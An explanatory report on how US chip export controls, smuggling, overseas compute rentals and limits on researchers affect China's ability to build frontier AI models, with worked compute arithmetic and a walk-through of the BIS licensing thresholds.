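# Chips, researchers and open sharing: how export controls and limits on talent shape who can build frontier AI

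## What it takes to build a frontier AI model, and what China says is missing

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Only a handful of companies build them. The US companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, are some months behind. The US government restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Both governments restrict the movement of some AI researchers, and in 2026 both also began controlling finished models.

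Chinese leaders mostly object to the American restrictions in general terms, but in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang said specifically that a shortage of chips and limits on the exchange of talent were holding AI back. Judging that claim requires knowing what goes into a frontier model, and how much of it.

### Chips, people, data, money and electricity

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Analysts commonly compare them with Nvidia's H100, converting faster or slower chips into "H100 equivalents" by their peak speed. Electricity runs and cools the chips. The model learns from data, mostly text and computer code. Researchers choose the design, prepare the data and keep the training from going wrong. Developers need money to pay for all of this, but they can't buy chips that the seller isn't legally allowed to deliver.

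*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) breaks down the full cost of developing several leading models, including experiments. Computing hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% (including the company shares they received), and energy only 2–6%. Budgets have grown enormously since those models were built. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026 alone, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips. Energy's small share of the cost somewhat understates its importance, because a data centre cannot run its chips without enough electricity. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes.

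*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models that anyone may download, illustrates the need for data and people. The larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, learned from 33 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other long documents. DeepSeek's staff filtered out mass-produced machine-generated text, which can degrade a model that learns from it.

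The model's error spiked repeatedly during training, even after the team went back to an earlier saved state. DeepSeek's researchers traced the spikes to extreme values in one part of the network and found two fixes that worked, though they did not fully understand why. Much of what experienced researchers contribute is knowing, or quickly finding out, why a run on thousands of expensive chips is failing. In this case DeepSeek published the fixes, so other laboratories can now use them for free.

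### The arithmetic of a training run

The size of a training run is a count of FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A simple rule gives it:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters, or weights, are the learned numbers that make up the model. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the factor of 6. Running one token forward through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, in effect a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6.

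Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design called "mixture of experts". For these models, the rule counts only the active parameters, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) does in its estimates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion of them per token, so its main training run took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Training would have taken about 33 times as much compute if the model had used every parameter for every token.

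*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) examined how a developer should divide a given compute budget between a larger model and more data, by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting curves to the results. It found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times the data. Compute limits both because the amount needed grows with model size multiplied by the amount of data.

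The chips have to supply that number of operations:

FLOP delivered = chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × time

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, about ten times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, would need roughly 33,000 chips to finish in 100 days. This assumes each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to an H100's, and achieves 35% of it, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip would deliver 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 million, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

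A developer can make up for less of any term in that product with more of another. Chips of half the speed can do the job if the developer has 66,000 of them or waits 200 days. If the chips achieve only 15% of their peak, the number rises to about 77,000. A country denied the fastest chips therefore needs more chips, more electricity and more time to build a given model, but the rule doesn't put any particular model out of reach. It also makes engineers who can keep the chips busy more valuable.

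The run in this example uses about 79 million chip-hours. At the rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, it would cost between $120 million and $240 million. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had about 1.5 kilowatts of data centre capacity for each H100 equivalent. At that rate, the 33,000 chips would need about 50 megawatts.

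Companies have already done training runs on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. On the assumptions above, that run would occupy 165,000 chips for 100 days. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer runs rather than to hardware.

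### Where most of the compute goes

The final training run is the smaller part of what a developer spends on compute. Developers first run small-scale trials, test ideas that mostly fail, generate artificial training data, and train whole models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. Final runs took 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% of $216 million at the Chinese company Z.ai, and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax, another Chinese company. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it falls to about 12% without that model family. These are also shares of spending rather than of FLOP, and the two differ because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Still, the proportion is similar at companies of very different sizes in two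 countries, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to OpenAI.

After the main run, developers train the model further by trial and reward, which the field calls reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a checker scores the attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. DeepSeek's staff used this method to train a separate specialist model for each field, then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. This stage uses chips inefficiently because the model has to write out all its attempts, and writing uses a chip much less fully than reading does. Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training runs chips at 15–35% of peak speed. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in their main text and as little as 1–10% in their appendix, so the real figure is evidently uncertain.

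Compute use in the other stages of development can grow even when the final training run shrinks. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, the final run for OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor's, but developing the model probably took more compute in total, including experiments.

Developers also need compute for inference, which means running the finished model for users or for their own research. OpenAI spent about $2 billion on inference in 2024, compared with $5 billion on research and training. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that by 2025 the company was dividing its compute about evenly between inference and research and training.

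At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. The 33,000 chips in the worked example are 2% of that. So a country with a chip shortage could easily own enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but far fewer than its developers need to run experiments beforehand and serve customers afterward.

### What Li Qiang said in 2025

Li opened the World AI Conference, an annual government-sponsored event in Shanghai, on 26 July 2025. The news agencies reported his speech in slightly different words, and the differences matter for a claim about bottlenecks. Reuters' first dispatch, *China's Premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (Goh, 2025), listed a lack of high-end chips and restrictions on talent exchange as "constraints", and reported separately that Li wanted to break through bottlenecks. A fuller Reuters version with the same title (2025) called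 the same two things "challenges". A later Reuters report, *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*, said in the now familiar wording that the bottlenecks "included an insufficient supply of AI chips and restrictions on talent exchange".

That last phrase is Reuters' paraphrase. The French agency AFP, in eNCA's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*, quoted Li directly on the "insufficient supply of computing power and chips" and described it as a bottleneck to progress. The claim about chips is therefore well attested, while the claim about talent rests on Reuters' summaries, which agree with one another. Li does not rank one shortage above the other in any of those summaries.

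Li did not name the United States, but warned that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would make AI "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises", according to Bloomberg's translation, carried by TechCentral. Li also did not say whose restrictions on talent were at fault, and China limits the travel of some of its own researchers. Li proposed openness as a remedy, saying China would "actively promote" open-source AI, according to eNCA. In practice that mostly means open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

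Two English summaries in Chinese state media, Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (Wang and Gong, 2025) and China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), reported the offer to share open-source technology but left out the complaint about shortages of chips and talent. Admitting a shortage may have conflicted with a national drive for self-reliance, or the summaries may just have been short.

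### What Xi Jinping said in 2026

A year later President Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the same conference. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Ng and Chan (2026), in the Associated Press report *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, describe the national security point as a longstanding Chinese complaint and give the American-led technology curbs as its background. Xi did not mention chips or limits on researchers.

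The sentence about overstretching ends a passage in which Xi calls for more caution. He said AI must be "secure and controllable", with laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep it under human control. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati also counts the speech as Xi's first known mention of a loss of control specific to AI. The two halves of Xi's message are in tension, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. Beijing itself moved towards controls on Chinese models in 2026.

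### How one would recognise a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage holds back output most. An input can be scarce without being the bottleneck. Chips are scarce in America too, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the rental price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in 2026. Every laboratory wants more chips, and probably more good researchers as well. Chips, rather than researchers, are a Chinese laboratory's bottleneck if 10% more chips with the same staff would produce a better model than 10% more equally able researchers with the same chips.

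Nobody can run that experiment, but some observations come close. If chips are the bottleneck, a laboratory's models should improve faster when a large delivery arrives and fall behind when supplies stop, while its staff stays the same. Developers should pay well above the world price, go abroad for capacity, or limit how much customers can use their models. Some of this is already visible. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that, according to Chinese practitioners, training frontier models still relies largely on foreign hardware, which they reach through offshore partners. Large numbers of capable chips standing idle in Chinese data centres would be evidence that chips are not the bottleneck.

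If talent were the bottleneck, teams with similar chips and the same published methods would produce models of very different quality. Runs would fail because of problems that a more experienced group would have caught, and losing a few people would set a company back by months. Even that evidence would not fully support Li's complaint, which was about restrictions on *exchange*. A country that trains plenty of researchers at home may lose little when they cannot travel. To support the complaint, one would have to show that the missing visits, jobs and collaborations would have changed the models.

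The two inputs are also hard to separate, because good researchers can reduce the number of chips a laboratory needs. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a million tokens of text, the larger model needs only 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, although it activates more parameters. But researchers find such savings through experiments, which also require chips. A laboratory with too few chips tests fewer ideas, so outsiders may think it lacks good ones. The capability gap, the number of months by which Chinese models trail the frontier, doesn't show which shortage is responsible.

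How many chips a developer needs may also depend on whether it wants to follow or to lead. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip much of the experimentation. The evidence is thin, because MiniMax's spending fits that pattern but Z.ai's does not. If they are right, a developer with ample chips for catching up could still have far too few to get ahead.

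## How US rules decide which chips may be sold to China

The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China but has never banned them all. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export controls, sets limits on chip performance, and sellers generally need a licence only for chips above those limits. Until 2026, BIS refused almost all such licences for China. It has changed the limits or its licensing policy several times since October 2022, and Nvidia has twice designed new chips to perform just below the limits.

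The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of these chips, so many would reach buyers without passing through the United States. BIS controls them through its foreign direct product rules, which extend American export restrictions to goods made abroad with American technology or software.

### From chip to licence

A seller begins with the chip. The control list has an entry for fast processors, numbered 3A090, which uses two measures. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP:

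TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate for multiplying two numbers and adding a third, in trillions per second. Each multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet is usually 2 × MacTOPS. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels this out. A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

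The other measure divides that score by the area of the chip's processing silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the thresholds, which date from October 2023. A data centre chip falls under the entry if it matches any row of this table.

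| TPP | Performance density | Part of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

The control-list entry does not cover chips for games and other uses outside data centres unless their total processing performance (TPP) reaches 4,800. Computers that contain a controlled chip also need a licence.

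Whether a chip needs a licence then depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and China belongs to D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Exporting chips in 3A090.b to that group or two others requires a licence, except for some friendly countries. From January 2025, the printed rules required a licence to export the faster chips in 3A090.a to any country. BIS did not enforce that requirement, and a rule of 16 November 2026 went back to lists of countries.

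The seller also has to know who the buyer is and what the chips are for. A Chinese company can't avoid the controls by taking delivery in another country, because the licence policy depends on where the buyer and its parent company are headquartered. Military users and organisations on the Entity List, the US list of foreign bodies that need a licence for controlled goods and rarely get one, face further restrictions. Since 2022 a seller has also needed a licence for many chips below every threshold in the table if they are going into a Chinese "supercomputer", which BIS defines as a system capable of 200 quadrillion single-precision (32-bit) operations per second, or 100 quadrillion at double precision, within 41,600 cubic feet.

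If the sale needs a licence, the result depends largely on the review policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under a "presumption of denial", BIS expects to refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Under "case-by-case review", BIS and other agencies weigh each application without that presumption. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) put most applications to sell advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial.

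### The sums for an H100 and an H20

NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure relies on sparsity, a technique that doubles the quoted speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, about 989.5 trillion, so the H100's TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. This is more than three times the 4,800 limit. NVIDIA (2022) gives the area of the die, the piece of silicon that does the processing, as 814 square millimetres, so the density is about 19.4, which is also high enough to require a licence.

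Nvidia made the H20 for China. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 296 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying either number of trillions by its bit length gives a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would need a licence.

The density limit explains why Nvidia had to sell its Chinese customers a large, expensive chip with much of its silicon switched off. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, only 78 of the 144 processing cores on the full H100 design are active in the H20. Idle silicon still counts towards the area, so on the full 814 square millimetres the H20's density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the chip would have needed a licence.

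| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 989.5 | 148 | 989.5 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

### Two thresholds and two redesigned chips

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022) and had a processing performance of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, barely met both limits. Its speed of 312 trillion operations per second gives a processing performance of 4,992, and its interconnect ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

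The interconnect matters because no single chip can hold and train a large model. Developers spread the work over thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results, so a slow connection leaves them idle. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could keep the full arithmetic speed and slow the connection. The A800, a version of the A100 for China, ran its connection at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in March 2023. In congressional testimony (*Written Testimony*), Gregory Allen, an export control specialist, describes the H800 as a degraded H100 that Nvidia developed to comply with the rule.

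The H800's slower connection to other chips didn't limit it enough for BIS's purposes. Engineers can partly compensate for a slow connection by having chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they are calculating. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released at the end of 2024, on 2,048 H800s in less than two months.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which removed the interconnect test and replaced the old limits with the present ones. BIS explained, in a passage quoted by Export Compliance Daily, that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training. The density measure deals with another possible workaround, splitting a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia had cut the H100 into four chips for customers to connect, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, under the 4,800 limit, but its density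 would still be 19.4, so it would still need a licence. Nvidia would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces before the TPP of each fell below 1,600, and customers would then have ten times as many chips to connect.

Nvidia had to stop shipping the H800 on 23 October 2023, about seven months after announcing it. The H800 had fast arithmetic but a slowed interconnect. The revised rule no longer limited interconnect speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second and slowed its arithmetic instead. The rule also did not limit how fast a finished chip could read its own memory, and the H20 does this faster than the H100.

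### Slow arithmetic with fast memory

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do about two operations with each weight. If a model has 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, and serves a single user, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read the 70 gigabytes and an H20 needs 17.5. The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip. The H20 therefore generates about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48, although the H100 is nearly seven times as fast at arithmetic.

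That calculation gives the H20 an advantage of 19%, almost the same as the 20% in *The H20 Problem*, published in April 2025 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The advantage doesn't hold for every kind of inference. When a company serves many users together, the chip reads the weights once for all of them but does the arithmetic separately for each. In this example, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. Long conversations make memory more important again, because the chip also has to read the stored context of each one. Reading a long prompt suits the H100, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once.

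Training, like reading a prompt, processes many thousands of tokens together. The chip does a lot of arithmetic with each weight it fetches, so the speed of that arithmetic limits how fast training runs. The 10^26 FLOP run that would occupy 33,000 H100-class chips for 100 days would need between 87,000 and 195,000 H20s to finish in the same time. The range comes from the Institute for Progress' assumption that an H20 achieves 40–90% of its peak speed, compared with 35% in the earlier example. Some difference is reasonable because the H20's memory can more easily supply data as fast as its slow arithmetic uses it, but 90% seems optimistic.

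When BIS wrote the 2023 thresholds, building a frontier model seemed to depend mainly on training, and the H20 was poor at training. Reasoning models weakened that assumption. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so a developer can get better answers by using more computing power for inference. Reinforcement learning and producing artificial training data also depend on inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticised the controls for focusing on training hardware when inference was becoming a source of new capability. The Institute for Progress proposed adding memory bandwidth to the control thresholds.

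### The Diffusion Rule

BIS had meanwhile tried to control where chips went worldwide. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy with few restrictions. A large middle tier could buy limited quantities, or more if the buyers accepted security requirements such as on-site inspections. China and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred from buying.

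The rule also created the first export control on model weights, which covered the most capable closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights). *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the purpose as keeping middle-tier countries at least a generation behind a frontier of 10^26 training FLOP. xAI went well past that number with Grok 4 in mid-2025.

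Chip companies and allied governments objected to the rule, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule, including the control on weights, until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it was unclear which parts were still valid in the eighteen months between. During that time, the printed regulations still included a worldwide licence requirement that the government had said it would not enforce.

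### The H20 ban and its reversal

By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. The Institute for Progress called this more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis and at the time the largest in the world. That is the ratio of chip counts, but Colossus's 200,000 chips were faster, and their total peak computing speed was roughly equal to that of the 1.3 million H20s. The order would still provide much more capacity than Colossus for inference, where memory speed matters more.

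The H20 was below every threshold, so the Institute for Progress relied on the supercomputer rule instead. About 2,700 H20s meet BIS's definition of a supercomputer, and the institute estimated that they fit easily within the volume limit. To comply, the three companies would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 separate small clusters, which makes little sense for AI. The institute also argued that Tencent had probably broken the rule already, because training its Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months. This evidence is weaker, because the public instructions that mention H20s cover only the model's fine-tuning.

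The government reached the same conclusion. Shortly after the institute published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that officials had told it the supercomputer restrictions covered H20 exports to China. BIS can impose such restrictions by letter to a single company, without changing any threshold. The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration allowed H20 sales again, though neither the chip's specifications nor the published thresholds had changed.

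### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in return for a 25% payment to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is the same as the H100's and about 6.7 times the H20's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 as well suited to both large-scale training and inference. Trump declined to allow sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips made for China.

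The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The thresholds in 3A090 did not change, so an H200 still needs a licence, but BIS changed how it reviews the application. It now reviews applications for China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, at about 15,800 and 4,800. The revision brought memory bandwidth into the rules, but with a ceiling well above the H20's 4,000.

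To get that review, the seller has to certify a long list of things, including:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American customers.
- Total exports of the product to China, measured in TPP, do not exceed half of what American customers have received since its launch.
- No military or weapons user will own the chips or reach them remotely, and the buyer screens its own customers.
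- A cloud provider using the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory has tested samples from every shipment on US soil.

BIS can check sales and supply against records in the United States, but it has a much harder time finding out who uses a chip in a Chinese data centre. Certifications about users depend largely on what the buyer tells the seller. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely, but the rule does not require inspections after delivery.

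The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the H200 for a data centre in another country still faces a presumption of denial, as does a seller shipping directly from Taiwan. The rule does not include the 25% payment. At the same time, the US government acted under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing, so an import duty is one way to collect the 25%. BIS expected only about a hundred extra licence applications a year, and the Chinese government refused the H200.

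### What the controls are for

BIS justified the 2022 rule by citing military modernisation, the design of nuclear and other weapons, and mass surveillance. It restricted sales to all of China, not just the Chinese army and police, partly because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes it hard to tell civilian from military buyers. A month before the rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had set a broader goal, calling for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Bargaining became a third purpose in 2025, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as a negotiating chip in trade talks with China.

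These purposes call for different rules. An army that wants to run a few models for planning or surveillance may need only thousands of chips, so a volume cap like the one on the H200 does little to stop it. A cap can help keep a lead in frontier AI, which depends on total compute. A government that uses controls to bargain must be willing to lift them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a chip is too dangerous to sell.

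### The case for selling, and the reply

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that American companies should compete for Chinese customers. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software find it hard to switch, so sales keep them on American technology. A ban gives Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, a protected market and the revenue to improve. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* adds that controls have accelerated Chinese investment in domestic chips and may cost American firms revenue that would pay for research. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted part of this reasoning in a 2026 press release, in which Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

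Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. But Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, rejects that interest as the whole explanation for the administration's policy and sees a serious strategic argument for exporting inference capacity. Anthropic has an interest on the other side because it competes with Chinese developers. In April 2025 it supported the H20 ban and argued that controls would have the most effect immediately, because it expected powerful AI as early as 2027.

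Much of the disagreement is about whether an American chip sold to China replaces a Chinese one or adds to the total. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, then in the short run an H200 replaces none of them and adds its full computing power to China's total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the controls because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. The case for selling is stronger over a longer period, since lost sales could slow Huawei's investment. But the Chinese government wants domestic chips for security and has seen Washington cut off supplies before, so it would probably keep paying for them whatever Nvidia was allowed to sell.

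The Institute for Progress raised another objection in 2025, that Nvidia was already selling every chip it could get made. Each H20 for China used manufacturing capacity that could have produced chips for American or allied buyers, so a ban would cost Nvidia less than the full value of the lost Chinese orders. The supply conditions on the H200 are meant to address this objection.

Asia Society describes a possible compromise, a sliding scale on which the permitted chip would improve as the frontier advances, staying a set distance behind it. Nvidia would not have to design a new chip for every fixed limit, and American companies would keep some of the Chinese market. The effect on China's total compute would depend on how far behind the permitted chip was and how many chips BIS approved. The H200 is about one generation behind Blackwell, but it does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as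 the H20, so allowing its sale is a far larger concession for training than allowing the H20 was.

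## Smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, and the rule of November 2026

Chinese developers have used smuggling and overseas rentals to get access to American AI chips that they could not legally buy. Smugglers bring the chips into China without a licence, which is a crime under American law. When a Chinese company rents chips, they stay in a data centre in Malaysia or another third country, and its engineers use them over the internet. Renting was largely lawful until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for large-scale use.

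Both routes complicate Li Qiang's complaint about a chip shortage. A laboratory that can rent enough chips abroad doesn't have a shortage, no matter how few Nvidia sells in China.

### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so published figures are rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It relied largely on public reporting, which misses undetected shipments.

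If those chips were as fast as an H100, the low figure would be less than a third of the 33,000 needed to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The middle figure would be enough for four such runs at once, but only if the chips were kept together. Chips scattered among many buyers can still run finished models, but they are of little use for training a frontier model.

Court cases are firmer evidence, though they cover only the smuggling that investigators caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips. The same day, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York brought a much larger case against three people connected with the American server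 maker Super Micro. They allege that the three helped sell about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-east Asia, knowing that many would go on to China.

Investigators often lose track of chips in a third country. In February 2025 Singapore's police raided more than 20 locations, arrested nine people and charged three of them with fraud (Lim, Fortune, 2025). The servers in that case had gone on to Malaysia, but Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the authorities did not know for certain whether the servers had stayed there (*Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, Fortune, 2025).

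BIS had very few people to investigate such cases. In 2025 it had only one export control officer for all of South-east Asia and Australia.

### Why renting was legal

American export law controls things that cross a border, such as hardware, software code and technical information. A customer who runs a program on someone else's computer receives only the results. BIS advised in January 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

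For AI, though, the result of the computation can be a frontier model. A developer can send its data to a rented cluster, train there and take the weights home. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up 1.6 terabytes and fit on one hard drive. A Chinese company that rented 33,000 chips for 100 days would have the same model as one that had imported them.

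Chinese companies could not buy chips for their own data centres abroad as freely as they could rent computing power, because since November 2023 sellers had needed a licence for any buyer with a Chinese parent. It became less clear whether that requirement still applied after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had rewritten parts of the same regulations. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to get high-end chips in the meantime. The requirement didn't affect companies that rented, because someone else owned the chips.

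How much computing power Chinese companies rented is uncertain, and BIS gave no figure when it announced the new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Diffusion Rule went unenforced. At $30,000 a chip, each billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips, enough for the 10^26 FLOP run. These data centres may also have served other customers, so the purchases are an upper limit on what Chinese companies used. Even so, the scale is consistent with what Chinese practitioners told Asia Society about reliance on offshore partners.

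### What the November rule requires

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, three days after its release. Renting out computing power still doesn't count as an export in itself, but a seller now needs a licence for the chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

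"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. This threshold is low for training. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 amount to 2.7 times the threshold. On 760 H100s, the main training run for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 14 months, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 12 years.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are "linked", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A developer therefore can't get around the limit by training one large model across connected sites that each stay under it. Smaller rentals at unconnected sites remain legal and could be enough for early experiments or serving users.

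The rule also applies to chips that left the United States before it existed. If a data centre starts providing computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they took no part in exporting the chips. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

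BIS will review these applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that long applied to sales of advanced chips to China. So Chinese companies may still be able to rent large clusters, but they will now need the US government's permission.

The licence requirement doesn't cover "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same national security threat. The exception matters to several of China's largest AI developers because they also run shopping or video services. But chips used to rank videos can also train language models.

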